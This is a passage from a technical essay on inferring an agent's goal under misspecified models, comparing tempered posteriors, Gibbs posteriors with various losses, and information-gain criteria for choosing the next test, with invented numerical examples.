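with the sum running over the actions. This factor depends on the candidate and on the test, but not on what the agent did. If it is the same for every candidate, it cancels and the two updates agree. That is the case for C and W, whose predictions mirror each other. At η = 0.25 the noisier version of C predicts the coin with probability 0.586, and one visit to the coin takes C from 0.5 to 0.586 under either method.

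The same confusion arose over neural networks, in a claim that a tempered posterior is just the ordinary posterior for a modified model. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, point out that this claim overlooks the normalising constant, which varies with the network's parameters. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, shows that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior if one changes the prior as well as the likelihood. In terms of goals, the new prior is the old one multiplied by c_g for every test the tester has run. When η is below 1, c_g is smallest for a candidate that predicts one action with certainty and largest for one that gives every action equal probability. So compared with the ordinary posterior for the noisier agent, the tempered posterior favours candidates that make vague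 predictions.

The difference can change which goal comes out as most probable. If the tester adds goal K, "collect keys", and tests the agent on a level without keys, K gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin or the wall, so it predicts a 0.5 probability of going to the coin at any β. We can compare C with K at η = 0.25 for an agent that actually goes to the coin 60% of the time.

| Change in the log odds of C over K | Power likelihood | Noisier agent |
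|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to the coin | +0.118 | +0.158 |
| Agent goes to the wall | −0.229 | −0.188 |
| Average when q = 0.6 | −0.021 | +0.020 |

With tempering, the tester slowly becomes certain of K, because C's prediction stays at 0.8 and K's at 0.5, and the true rate of 0.6 is closer to 0.5. If she instead assumes a noisier agent, C's prediction moves to 0.586, almost exactly the true rate, and she becomes certain of C at about the same speed. Assuming noise gives the better answer if the agent has a weak preference for the coin. But if the agent is heading somewhere else and often passes the coin on the way, both methods leave her certain of a false hypothesis.

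When the noise is Gaussian with a known variance σ², as in many straight-line fits, the normalising constant is the same for every candidate line, so tempering is the same as assuming a variance of σ²/η. The improvement that Sloman and colleagues got by assuming more noise is therefore some indirect evidence for tempering, at least in models of this type.

Another advantage of assuming noise is that the tester can estimate β from the data. She can't estimate η the same way, because raising a probability below 1 to a smaller power makes it larger, so the best fit would be η = 0 whatever the agent did. She therefore needs a different method to choose η.

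To see what estimating β can achieve, let C allow any rate of going to the coin between 0.5 and 1, and W any rate between 0 and 0.5, with all rates equally probable before testing. If the true rate is 0.5, one of the goals has more than 95% of the probability in about 9% of runs after 100 tests, and in about 10% after any larger number. This is much better than the result with a fixed exponent, because the wider predictions include the agent's true rate. The tester has therefore removed the misspecification instead of giving the evidence less weight to allow for it.

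A low estimate of β can also be a sign that the correct objective is missing from the candidates. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) considers a robot that infers what a person wants from the person's actions. If none of the robot's candidate objectives is right, the actions will look far from optimal under all of them and the estimated β will be low. The robot could then stop and ask for clarification. For a goal tester, a low β is ambiguous, because it can come from a clumsy agent that wants the coin or from a competent agent with an unlisted goal.

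### When a larger exponent would be better

When a model is misspecified, the best exponent is sometimes above 1. Researchers working on Bayesian neural networks often find that forecasts improve when η is above 1, and they call this the *cold posterior effect*. Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, interpret such an exponent as counting each observed label more than once. Zhang shows that the effect appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that some other posterior would do better on both the observed data and new data. One common cause is a model that allows for more randomness in the labels than carefully selected data contain.

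A goal tester would be in the same position if C predicted 0.8 and the agent went to the coin 95% of the time. C would be misspecified, but too cautious, so a small η would only slow her down. Exponents below 1 help when predictions are overconfident, so the tester needs some reason to think hers are before using one. The loop gives her a reason because, as the previous section explained, it tends to pick tests on which the predictions are overconfident.

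### Few tests and many tests

If a fixed exponent only changes the speed of learning, its effect on forecasts should fade as data accumulate. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the power posterior has concentrated, it makes nearly the same forecasts at every η within a fixed positive range, whether or not the model is right. In one of their simulations, they estimated the mean of a normal distribution 1,000 times, with exponents from 0.01 to 100. The distance between the forecasts and the truth hardly changed over a wide range of exponents.

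The running example behaves the same way. Suppose the agent has gone to the coin in exactly 60% of tests, its true rate, and the tester forecasts the next test with the weighted average of C's and W's predictions.

| Tests so far | Forecast at η = 1 | Forecast at η = 0.25 | Odds for C at η = 1 | Odds for C at η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | about a trillion to 1 | about 1,000 to 1 |

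After ten tests the smaller exponent gives a much better forecast, though the exact match with 0.6 is luck. After 100 tests the forecast is 0.80 with either exponent, which is off by 20 percentage points. McLatchie and colleagues stress that tempering the likelihood doesn't fix the forecasts if the best-fitting hypothesis is itself badly calibrated. They mention a proposal to raise the predictions to the power η as well, which in the example would lower C's forecast to 0.586, the same figure as for the noisier agent.

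Their theorem is about forecasts, but a goal tester cares more about the probabilities of the goals. The last two columns show that those probabilities can still differ by a factor of a billion when the forecasts no longer differ. The theorem also assumes that the posterior concentrates around one best hypothesis, which is false when C and W fit equally well. McLatchie and colleagues add that it doesn't apply to coarsened posteriors, because those never concentrate.

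Many goal tests will be short, since each one may need a specially built level or scenario. In short tests the exponent η noticeably affects both forecasts and conclusions, but the data contain little information about which exponent to use. When McLatchie and colleagues chose η by cross-validation, which scores forecasts on held-out observations, small samples mostly led to an exponent of zero, which ignores the data, or an infinite one, which ignores the prior. With larger samples, many exponents forecast about equally well, so the scores could not single one out. A tester who wants to set η by how well it forecasts will have to rely on the early tests, before the posterior concentrates.

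## Replacing the likelihood by a loss

When the candidate list and the tests are fixed, tempering can't change which candidate the tester ends up with, but a Gibbs posterior can, because it may score the candidates by something other than the probability they assigned to the agent's behaviour.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, developed the method for people who want to learn one quantity and don't trust any model of the whole data. To learn the median of a population, for example, it is enough to have the loss |θ − y|, the distance between a proposed median θ and an observation y. For goals, write ℓ(g; t, y) for the loss of candidate g when test t had outcome y, and L(g) for the sum of its losses so far. The Gibbs posterior is

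p_η(g | data) = p(g) × exp(−η L(g)) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all candidates)

and the log odds are

log odds of g over h = prior log odds + η × [L(h) − L(g)]

With the *log loss*, −ln p(y | g, t), this is the power posterior, and with η = 1 it is Bayes' rule.

The target of the update is the candidate with the smallest expected loss under the agent's actual behaviour. With the log loss, that is the best-fitting candidate, but another loss may have a different target. *Gibbs optimal design of experiments* (Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, 2025) defines the target relative to the design of the experiment, so here too the target can depend on which tests the tester runs. If η is fixed and only one candidate has the smallest expected loss, that candidate's posterior probability still approaches 1 as tests accumulate.

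### One batch or one test at a time

The exponential in the formula comes from a requirement that Bissiri and colleagues call *coherence*. Updating on one test and then on another should give the same posterior as updating on both together. This matters to an adaptive tester because she updates after every test.

They treat the new distribution over candidates, ν, as a decision with a cost. It should favour candidates with low loss, and it should not stray too far from the prior. The total cost is

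Σ ν(g) L(g) + D(ν, p)

where D is a divergence still to be determined. They assume that it has the form Σ p(g) f(ν(g)/p(g)) for some convex function f. The KL divergence belongs to this family, with f(x) = x ln x. At the minimum, every candidate satisfies

L(g) + f′(ν(g)/p(g)) = the same constant

Now suppose that two tests arrive in turn. Each update multiplies a candidate's probability by some ratio, so over two updates the ratios multiply while the losses add. A single combined update can only give the same answer if f′ turns products into sums:

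f′(xy) = f′(x) + f′(y) − f′(1)

*A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information* (2011) shows that this forces f′(x) to be k ln x plus a constant, with k positive. D is then k times the KL divergence, and the distribution that minimizes the objective is the Gibbs posterior with η = 1/k.

The argument assumes that losses from separate tests add up, that the objective is an expected loss plus a divergence of the stated form, that f is differentiable, and that the minimum is unique. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) adds that coherence must hold for every prior, parameter space, loss and data set, which is much more than one tester needs for her own short list.

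The exponential form doesn't seem to depend on these particular assumptions. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) derives it for *possibility functions*, which give the most plausible candidate a score of 1 and don't need their scores to sum to a fixed total. Besides coherence, the derivation assumes that dropping some candidates leaves the relative scores of the others unchanged, that a set of candidates scores lower if their losses rise, and that adding the same constant to every loss has no effect. It also leaves η undetermined.

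Because the update is coherent, a tester who finds a bug in one of her levels can remove that level's result without starting again. *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) proves that multiplying the posterior by exp(+η × loss) for one observation and renormalising gives exactly the posterior from the remaining data. However, any later tests she chose because of the removed result stay in the record.

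A drawback of coherence is that it rules out the coarsened posterior of the previous section. With α = 10, 100 tests count as 9.1 ordinary tests when processed in one batch, but as 16.7 when processed in two batches of 50, with the posterior from the first batch used as the prior for the second. A tester who takes misspecification seriously may reasonably give up coherence to keep an exponent that falls as the number of tests grows.

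### Three losses on one trajectory

There are several ways to write a loss for an agent's goal. Suppose a level lasts 40 moves, and that the shortest route takes 10 moves to the coin and 20 to the right-hand wall. The agent takes a detour, touches the coin at move 16, and then runs on to the wall, which it reaches at move 25. (The numbers are again invented.)

The *0–1 loss* is 0 if the agent reached the object that the candidate predicts and 1 if it didn't. The tester records the object that the agent reached first, so C has a loss of 0 and W has a loss of 1.

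*Normalised regret* measures how far the trajectory fell short of the best possible one under the candidate goal:

regret(g) = (best score − actual score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

Suppose the score under each goal is one point for every move left when the agent reaches that goal's object. The worst score is zero under both goals. Under C the best score is 30 and the agent got 24, so the regret is 6/30 = 0.20. Under W the best score is 20 and the agent got 15, so the regret is 5/20 = 0.25.

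The log loss uses the predictions from the running example, 0.8 for C and 0.2 for W.

| Loss | C | W | Change in log odds of C over W at η = 1 | Probability of C, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.731 |
| Normalised regret | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.512 |
| Log loss | 0.223 | 1.609 | +1.386 | 0.800 |

For these two candidates, the 0–1 loss gives the same posteriors as tempering. Setting η = 1.386 gives Bayes' rule, and smaller values give the power posterior.

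Regret gives a very different result because it depends on the whole trajectory. An agent that picks up the coin and then runs to the wall scores nearly as well under W as under C, so the posterior hardly changes. Had the agent stopped at the coin, W's regret would have been 1 and the log odds would have risen by 0.8. A tester who records only the first object misses this distinction, which is useful in a game where the coin is often on the way to the wall.

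If the tester uses regret as the loss, she also doesn't have to specify how often an agent with a given goal makes mistakes. She does need a score for every trajectory under every goal, and she has to compute the best achievable score. That computation is easy in a small maze but may be impossible in an open-ended task. A clumsy agent is also a problem because it can have high regret under the goal it actually pursues.

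### Capping the effect of one observation

Now suppose a tall step stands between the coin and the wall, and the agent sometimes gets stuck there. The tester thinks an agent with goal W would get stuck 20% of the time. She thinks an agent with goal C would get stuck only 0.1% of the time, because the coin is on the near side of the step.

Under Bayes' rule, one such event moves the log odds by ln(0.2/0.001) = 5.3 nats towards W, which multiplies the odds by 200. Undoing this shift takes four visits to the coin. Tempering with η = 0.25 reduces the 5.3 nats to 1.3, but it shrinks the effect of each coin visit in the same proportion, so undoing the shift still takes four visits. Tempering cannot reduce the weight of a surprising observation relative to the others.

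If the loss stays between 0 and 1, no test can move the log odds between two candidates by more than η. A single observation therefore cannot eliminate a candidate, whereas under Bayes' rule or tempering it eliminates any candidate that gave the observed outcome probability zero.

The tester can have a cap and keep her probability predictions. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use a loss based on the *β-divergence*, which is robust to outliers. For one test with discrete outcomes it is

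ℓ_β(g; y) = −p(y | g)^(β−1) ÷ (β − 1) + (1/β) × Σ p(y′ | g)^β

with the sum running over all possible outcomes y′. As β approaches 1 this becomes the log loss, apart from a constant. At β = 2 it is, again apart from a constant, half the *Brier score*, the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, which meteorologists use to grade predictions of rain. Its values span a range of 1, so η is the cap here too.

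To compare the losses, let C predict the coin, the wall and getting stuck with probabilities 0.799, 0.200 and 0.001, and let W predict them with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The agent's goal is the coin, but the agent often overshoots and gets stuck at the step, so its true rates are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.20. The tester has the right goal on her list but has misjudged how an agent with that goal behaves.

| Change in log odds of C over W at η = 1 | Log loss | 0–1 loss | β-divergence, β = 2 |
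|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the coin | +1.385 | +1 | +0.480 |
| Agent reaches the wall | −1.099 | −1 | −0.519 |
| Agent gets stuck | −5.298 | 0 | −0.318 |
| Average at the true rates | −0.324 | +0.500 | +0.170 |

With the log loss, the average change favours W, so tempering only delays the wrong answer. The tester becomes certain of C with either of the other losses.

If her predictions are right, though, the cap discards good evidence. Suppose the agent's goal is W and it behaves exactly as W predicts. At η = 1, the expected log odds reach 99 to 1 after 4 tests with the log loss, 12 with the 0–1 loss and 17 with the β-divergence. Raising η speeds this up but also raises the cap.

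The cap also applies to each test separately, so it doesn't limit the total. In the two-outcome example with q = 0.5, after 100 tests the log odds under the 0–1 loss at η = 1 have typically moved 10 nats from their starting value, or to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

### Why score matching needs continuous outcomes

Another robust loss comes from *score matching*, which compares the slopes of the log predicted density and the log true density with respect to the outcome. Barlas and colleagues use a weighted version, in which an observation counts for less the further it lies from a central value, such as the model's average prediction.

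Score matching doesn't work on outcomes like "coin" and "wall", because there are no values between them and so no slope to calculate. Barlas and colleagues had a similar problem in an experiment on an agent's preferences between pairs of baskets. Their likelihood was not differentiable, so they used a power posterior instead. A goal tester could use score matching if she recorded something continuous, such as how close the agent came to the coin, but each candidate would then have to predict a smooth distribution of distances. For a plain choice between actions, the β-divergence is more natural.

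### The loss has no natural scale

Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that one is free to multiply a loss by any factor. Doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling η, so with an arbitrary loss the strength of the conclusion depends on how the tester sets η. Ordinary Bayesian inference avoids this because probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the scale of the log loss. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the posterior keeps its probabilistic meaning only if one calibrates the loss against the prior.

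The posterior can depend heavily on η, the weight given to the loss. Bissiri and colleagues grouped sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote share in presidential elections, using squared differences as the loss. They set η by asking how strongly the posterior should favour a grouping that passed a conventional significance test. A significance level of 0.99 gave a weight of 0.0036, and 0.999 gave 0.0012. Tripling η turns odds of 10 to 1 into 1,000 to 1, although they describe the weight as quite stable.

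When the candidates are goals, their losses can also be in different units. On the trajectory above, the agent fell 6 points short of the best score under C and 5 points short under W, so regret in points favours W, but normalised regret favours C. No value of η can settle which measure is right, because η multiplies the losses under C and W by the same factor.

As with tempering, the tester can't estimate η from the same data they use to infer the goal. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif run into the same problem when using possibility functions, and conclude that "one cannot learn how well one knows something". Lee and colleagues estimate η from held-out data instead.

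### A weight of 0.94 is not a 94% chance

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) object to calling every Gibbs posterior a belief. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is the negative log-likelihood of some probability model, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. This means there must be a factor, depending only on the outcome, that turns exp(−η × loss) into probabilities that sum to one over outcomes for every candidate.

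C and W pass this test with the 0–1 loss, which is why that loss could reproduce Bayes' rule. Most lists of goals will fail it. Even tempering fails it once "collect keys" is added to C and W, because the factor c_g from the previous section then differs between candidates.

When the test fails, McAlinn and Takanashi interpret the posterior as a decision rule, a set of weights for choosing among candidates at random. If the tester cared only about expected loss, she would put all the weight on the candidate with the lowest loss. The weights are spread out only because the objective also penalizes moving away from the prior, and η sets the size of that penalty. So if a Gibbs posterior gives C a weight of 0.94, the tester should not report a 94% chance that the agent pursues the coin.

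They also question the KL divergence penalty. Their justification for it requires that the problem split into independent parts whose losses add, and they list dependent time series among the cases where this is doubtful. An agent that remembers earlier episodes would produce a dependent time series.

One reply, made by Bissiri and colleagues, is that the ordinary posterior also loses its meaning once no candidate is right. They argue that a loss at least gives the update a definite target, and that one can hold beliefs about that target whether or not any model is true. This seems right, but a tester usually wants to know which goal the agent pursues, and that is a different thing from the listed goal with the lowest average regret.

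She also loses a way to compare two lists of candidates, for instance one with "move right" and one without. Under Bayes' rule she can check which list gave the data a higher probability. With a general loss, adding a constant to every loss on one list leaves that list's posterior unchanged but can reverse the comparison. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing forecasts of new observations instead, but this also requires candidates that predict probabilities.

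### Losses that reward vague goals

A poor loss can select a poor target even when the right goal is on the list and its predictions are exact. Suppose the tester adds candidate X, "touch any object". The agent always reaches either the coin or the wall, so X's 0–1 loss is always zero. If C is exactly right, it still has a loss of 1 in one test out of five. So the expected log odds of X over C rise by 0.2 per test at η = 1, and after 23 tests they correspond to odds of more than 99 to 1.

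Under Bayes' rule, X would have to divide its probability between the two outcomes. If it gave each 0.5, C would be favored over it by 99 to 1 after about 24 tests. The log loss and the β-divergence also penalize vague candidates, but the 0–1 loss and regret don't. For example, "stay alive" would have low regret on almost every level that a competent agent finishes, whatever else the agent was pursuing.

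McAlinn and Takanashi ask anyone using a loss to explain why it represents what they want to learn. A goal tester presumably wants to learn which goal best predicts what the agent will do in new situations, which favours a loss that scores probability forecasts. The β-divergence does this and also limits the damage from one badly wrong prediction. Regret is more useful when the tester can say what each goal rewards but can't assign probabilities to behaviour. In that case she should choose candidate goals that are about equally hard to satisfy, because otherwise the posterior is likely to favour whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

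## How down-weighting changes which test is chosen

After choosing a loss and an exponent, the tester still has to choose which level to run next. The ordinary expected information gain depends on three things that η can temper: the current belief p(g), the update p(g | y, t) that the tester would make after each outcome, and the forecast p(y | t) of how often each outcome will occur. The published criteria all use a down-weighted belief and update, and differ mainly in how they treat the forecast.

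### Tempering the current belief

Suppose the tester starts with equal probabilities for C, W and K ("collect keys"), and Bayes' rule updates them to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. With η = 0.25, the same data would give 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18, because each tempered probability is proportional to the fourth root of the ordinary one.

She can now run one of two levels. In the first, one corridor contains a coin and the other is empty. The probability that the agent takes the coin corridor is 0.8 under C and 0.5 under both W and K. The second level has no coin, and the agent can go to the wall or to some keys. The probability that it goes to the wall is 0.8 under W, 0.2 under K and 0.5 under C.

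| Expected gain (nats) | Coin or empty corridor | Wall or keys |
|---|---|---|
| Belief 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.0105 | 0.0095 |
| Belief 0.56, 0.26, 0.18 | 0.050 | 0.083 |

Both rows use the ordinary formula, so they differ only in the belief. She would run the level that checks C once more under the ordinary belief, but the one that separates W from K under the tempered belief, which makes that level's calculated gain about nine times as large. Tempering therefore keeps tests of the less likely candidates worth running for longer, which helps if C's lead is spurious but wastes tests if C is right.

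Tempering the belief doesn't help in the earlier example with path and ledge levels, where an early lead for either goal tended to reinforce itself. The tester's choice of level there depends only on which goal is ahead. A fixed η shrinks the lead but doesn't change which goal has it, so the tester would run the same levels in the same order.

### Forecasting outcomes with a separate distribution

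Overstall and colleagues note that a loss need not give probabilities for outcomes, so a tester who uses one may have no forecast to average over. They ask her to supply a separate forecast, the *designer distribution*, which she uses only to choose tests. It should be flexible enough to come close to the agent's true behaviour.

Their criterion works in four steps. The tester draws a possible agent from the designer distribution and finds the *target*, the candidate with the smallest expected loss for that agent. She then draws an outcome from the agent and calculates how much the Gibbs posterior would raise the log probability of the target. The value of the test is the average of this rise over many agents and outcomes:

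U(t) = average of ln [ p_η(target | y, t) / p(target) ]

(They use the log posterior without dividing by the prior, which makes no difference to the ranking when the candidates start out equally probable.)

The ordinary expected gain is the special case with the log loss, η = 1 and a designer distribution made up of the candidates, weighted by their prior probabilities. Overstall and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the ordinary gain implicitly assumes that the model is true.

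A tester with a better model of the agent's behaviour might still not use it for the analysis because, they argue, the designer distribution doesn't have to be useful for inference. In one of their examples, it gives every setting of the experiment its own average response, unrelated to the others. That distribution can represent almost any true relationship but can't be used to learn one. The equivalent for a goal test would be to give each type of level its own rate of going to the coin. Such a distribution could match "move right" as well as anything else, so it wouldn't show what the agent pursues.

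An example with two levels shows the effect. On the standard level, C and W predict the coin with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. On the unusual level from earlier, the tester's predictions were an overconfident 0.95 and 0.05. The designer distribution is uniform over rates between 0 and 1 on both levels. The target is C when the rate is above one half and W when it is below.

| Value of one test from even odds (nats) | Standard level | Unusual level |
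|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected gain | 0.193 | 0.495 |
| Designer distribution, η = 1 | 0.123 | −0.094 |
| Designer distribution, η = 0.25 | 0.072 | 0.118 |

At full weight (η = 1), testing at the unusual level is worse than not testing, because one outcome in four contradicts the target and cuts the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.05. At η = 0.25, a contradictory outcome cuts it only to 0.32, and the unusual level is again the better choice. Down-weighting can therefore make it safe to run tests that would mislead a tester who used Bayes' rule.

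The quality of the result depends on the designer distribution. Barlas and colleagues object that experimenters often can't name a distribution they know to be close to the truth. The uniform distribution above was deliberately chosen without using any knowledge of the agent, and a tester who has such knowledge would presumably do better.

Overstall and colleagues also show that how the exponent is set can change the design. They considered an experiment with 16 runs and three adjustable variables, meant to estimate the ten coefficients of a quadratic surface. The standard design for this problem never repeats a setting. They set the exponent from the scatter among repeated runs, so a design without repeats leaves the exponent undefined and has a value of minus infinity. The best design under their criterion has ten distinct settings and six repeats. It is 85% as efficient as the standard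 design if the quadratic model is correct.

A goal tester might accept a similar drawback because repeating a level shows, without relying on any candidate, how often the agent goes to the coin on that level. The ordinary gain doesn't include any value for checking the candidates' predictions this way.

### Weighting outcomes by the loss

Barlas and colleagues derive the weights from the loss itself and need no second distribution. For each outcome, let

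m(y | t) = Σ p(g) × exp(−η ℓ(g; t, y))

with the sum running over the candidates. This is the denominator of the Gibbs posterior. Dividing it by its total over all possible outcomes gives weights w(y | t) that sum to one. The *Gibbs expected information gain* is

GEIG(t) = Σ w(y | t) × KL( p_η(g | y, t) ‖ p(g) )

With the log loss and η = 1, it is the ordinary gain. As η approaches zero, so does the Gibbs gain.

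Barlas and colleagues describe the weights as how much the experimenter trusts what an outcome implies about the unknown quantity. They don't claim that she expects outcomes at these rates. Their guiding principle is that whatever decides an outcome's influence on her conclusions should also decide its influence on her choice of experiment. An outcome with a high loss under every candidate looks like contamination, so it should count for little in both.

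The first version of their paper, from November 2025, did not divide by the total, but the revised version does. This matters because the total can differ from test to test. Suppose η = 0.5, and the tester records which of four equally likely random seeds the game used. The seed is unrelated to the goal, but recording it splits each outcome into four, each with a quarter of the original probability and, after taking the square root, half the original weight. The four parts add up to twice the original weight, so without dividing by the total, the test would appear twice as informative.

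Normalising removes this problem only if every outcome is split in the same way. If the tester records the seed for one outcome but not the other, the split outcome gains weight and the other loses it. So with the log loss, the Gibbs gain, unlike the ordinary gain, depends partly on how finely the tester chooses to describe what the agent does.

The Gibbs gain also includes more than what the outcome reveals about the goal. Barlas and colleagues split it into two parts. The first is the *mutual information* between goal and outcome, another name for the expected information gain, calculated as if the weights were real probabilities. The second is the KL divergence from the prior to a reweighted prior. For the power posterior, the reweighted prior is the prior multiplied by the factor c_g from the comparison with noisier agents. The second part is zero when c_g is the same for every candidate,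 as it is on the standard level.

### A game against nature

Abdulsamad and colleagues consider both earlier criteria ad hoc, because each puts a Gibbs posterior into a formula designed for Bayes' rule. They instead assume that the model is wrong by a limited amount and derive the update and the criterion together from that assumption.

The setting is a game. The tester chooses a test, and an opponent called nature then chooses how goals and outcomes are really related. Nature picks a joint distribution r(g, y) whose KL divergence from the tester's model, p(g) p(y | g, t), may not exceed a fixed budget. The tester sees the outcome and reports a probability for each goal. Her payoff is the rise in the log probability of the true goal, relative to her prior. If she reports as well as anyone could under r, her expected payoff is

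KL( r(g, y) ‖ p(g) r(y) )

Nature minimizes this quantity. If its choices were unconstrained, it could make the goal and the outcome independent, and no test would provide any information about the goal.

A standard step in optimisation is to replace the budget by a price λ for each nat of divergence. Nature then minimises

KL( r ‖ p(g) r(y) ) + λ × KL( r ‖ p(g) p(y | g, t) )

The awkward term is r(y), because it changes as r does. But for a given r, the first divergence would only get larger if any other distribution ν(y) took the place of r(y). One can therefore write ν(y) instead and minimise over ν as well. For a fixed ν, setting the derivative with respect to r(g, y) to zero gives

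(1 + λ) ln r(g, y) = ln [p(g) ν(y)] + λ ln [p(g) p(y | g, t)] + constant

Now divide by 1 + λ and write η for λ/(1 + λ):

r(g, y) ∝ p(g) × ν(y)^(1−η) × p(y | g, t)^η

When the tester computes the probability of each goal after an outcome y, ν(y) is the same for every goal and cancels. This leaves the power posterior, p(g) p(y | g, t)^η, normalised. It is the correct update for someone who believes that outcomes follow the worst-case distribution under the penalty λ. That distribution is a geometric mixture of the tester's model and a distribution in which behaviour is unrelated to the goal, and η is the weight on the model.

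Putting this r back into the objective gives −(1 + λ) ln Σ ν(y)^(1−η) m(y | t), where m is the same sum over candidates as before, with the log loss. The smallest value comes from taking ν proportional to m^(1/η), and the result is

I_η(t) = −[η/(1 − η)] × ln Σ m(y | t)^(1/η)

with the sum running over outcomes. Information theorists call it *Sibson's α-mutual information*, with α equal to η. It approaches the ordinary gain as η approaches 1, falls as η falls, and reaches zero at η = 0.

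Starting from even odds on the standard level, the ordinary gain is 0.193 nats. Sibson's measure is 0.105 nats at η = 0.5 and 0.054 nats at η = 0.25. In the worst case at η = 0.25, an agent with goal C goes to the coin 59% of the time instead of 80%, and an agent with goal W goes there 41% of the time instead of 20%. These rates are 0.119 nats from the tester's model. C was 0.105 nats from the agent that went to the coin 60% of the time, so η = 0.25 guards against errors of about that size.

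The budget applies to the average over all the tests that the tester might run, and nature can use more of it on the informative ones. Every test therefore has the same Lagrange multiplier λ, and hence the same η.

The derivation shows what an exponent assumes, but it has two limits for goal testing. First, the agent's goal must be on the list, although Nature can change how often each goal occurs and how an agent with that goal behaves. The game can therefore represent "move right" only as a badly predicted C or W. Second, as Barlas and colleagues point out, the method covers only the power posterior, so a tester who prefers a capped loss such as the β-divergence can't use it.

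### Low exponents can narrow the tests

The Gibbs gain and Sibson's measure agree exactly in one important case. Suppose the unknowns are continuous weights, for example how much an agent values coins and how much it values keys. The tester has a Gaussian prior over the weights, and each outcome is a weighted sum of known features plus Gaussian noise with a known variance. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that their measure is then

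I_η = ½ ln det(I + ηM)

where I is the identity matrix and M compares the variation that the prior predicts in the outcomes with the variance of the noise. They note that the revised, normalised Gibbs gain has the same value. With Gaussian noise, tempering is the same as assuming 1/η times the noise variance, so both criteria equal the ordinary gain for that noisier experiment.

The formula depends on M only through its eigenvalues, which measure signal strength relative to noise in each independent direction. For example, a "focused" batch of tests might have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, so that it measures one combination of weights well and the other hardly at all, while a "balanced" batch might have eigenvalues 3 and 3.

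| Calculated gain (nats) | Focused (10, 0.1) | Balanced (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| η = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The balanced batch has the larger gain when η is above 0.51, and the focused batch has the larger gain when η is below it. At high η, a strong signal brings diminishing returns, since ln(1 + 10η) is much less than ten times ln(1 + η), so measuring both weights is more informative. At low η, the logarithm is nearly linear, so the gain is roughly ½η times the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 10.1 for the focused batch and 6 for the balanced one.

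Here the cautious tester concentrates her tests on the stronger signals, because she treats the results as so noisy that the weaker ones don't seem worth collecting. In the example with keys, tempering the belief had the opposite effect and drew attention to neglected candidates. A loop that tempers everything has both tendencies, and which one dominates depends on the available tests.

### Tests that rest on a near-zero probability

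With discrete outcomes, the two criteria can differ from each other, and both can favour tests that a cautious tester should distrust. Consider two levels:

- In test A, the coin is behind the starting point. The tester thinks an agent with goal C turns back for it with probability 0.2 and an agent with goal W with probability 0.001.
- In test B, C predicts that the agent goes to the coin with probability 0.7, and W predicts 0.3.

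The table gives each level's value, starting from even odds. One row applies η only in the hypothetical update and averages with the candidates' own forecast. One column shows test A with W's probability raised to 0.05. Values can be compared only within a row.

| Criterion | Test A | Test A with 0.05 for W | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gain | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.082 |
| η = 0.5 in the update only | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
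| Gibbs gain, η = 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Sibson's measure, η = 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.043 |

The ordinary gain is higher for B, but the other criteria are higher for A as long as W's probability is 0.001.

The update accounts for part of this, because tempering removes a larger share of the KL divergence produced by moderate evidence than of that produced by extreme evidence. If the agent goes to the coin in test B, the log odds move by 0.85 nats under Bayes' rule and by half of that at η = 0.5. For small movements, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so halving the movement leaves only about a quarter of it. Turning back in test A moves the log odds by 5.3 nats under Bayes' rule. Half of that still raises C to 0.93, and the divergence falls only from 0.66 to 0.45.

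The weights in the Gibbs gain add to the effect. Taking square roots brings a small probability closer to a large one, so turning back gets a weight of 0.20, about twice its probability of 0.10 under the candidates. This is how the Gibbs gain for test A can exceed the ordinary gain, even though the tester now trusts the data less. The larger weight also conflicts with the purpose of the weights, which was to reduce the influence of outcomes that are unlikely under the model.

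Sibson's measure favours A for a different reason. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that, for η near 1,

I_η(t) ≈ EIG(t) − [(1 − η)/2] × the variance of ln [p(g | y, t) / p(g)]

so the measure penalises tests that yield very different amounts of information from one run to the next. That variance is 0.151 for test B, where 30% of outcomes point to the wrong goal. It is only 0.064 for test A, which usually reveals very little but almost never misleads, provided the 0.001 is right. The ranking changes somewhere between η = 0.75 and η = 0.70.

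The proviso is the weak point, because a tester who has watched 100 agents with goal W and never seen one turn back can rule out, at the 95% level, only rates above about 3%. She has no good grounds for assuming a rate of 0.001 rather than 0.01, and for a hypothetical goal she may not have watched any agents. Yet her choice of test depends on the difference. At η = 0.5, Sibson's measure already favours B if the probability of turning back under W is 0.003, while the Gibbs gain favours A up to a probability between 0.03 and 0.04. The ordinary gain favours B even if the probability is zero.

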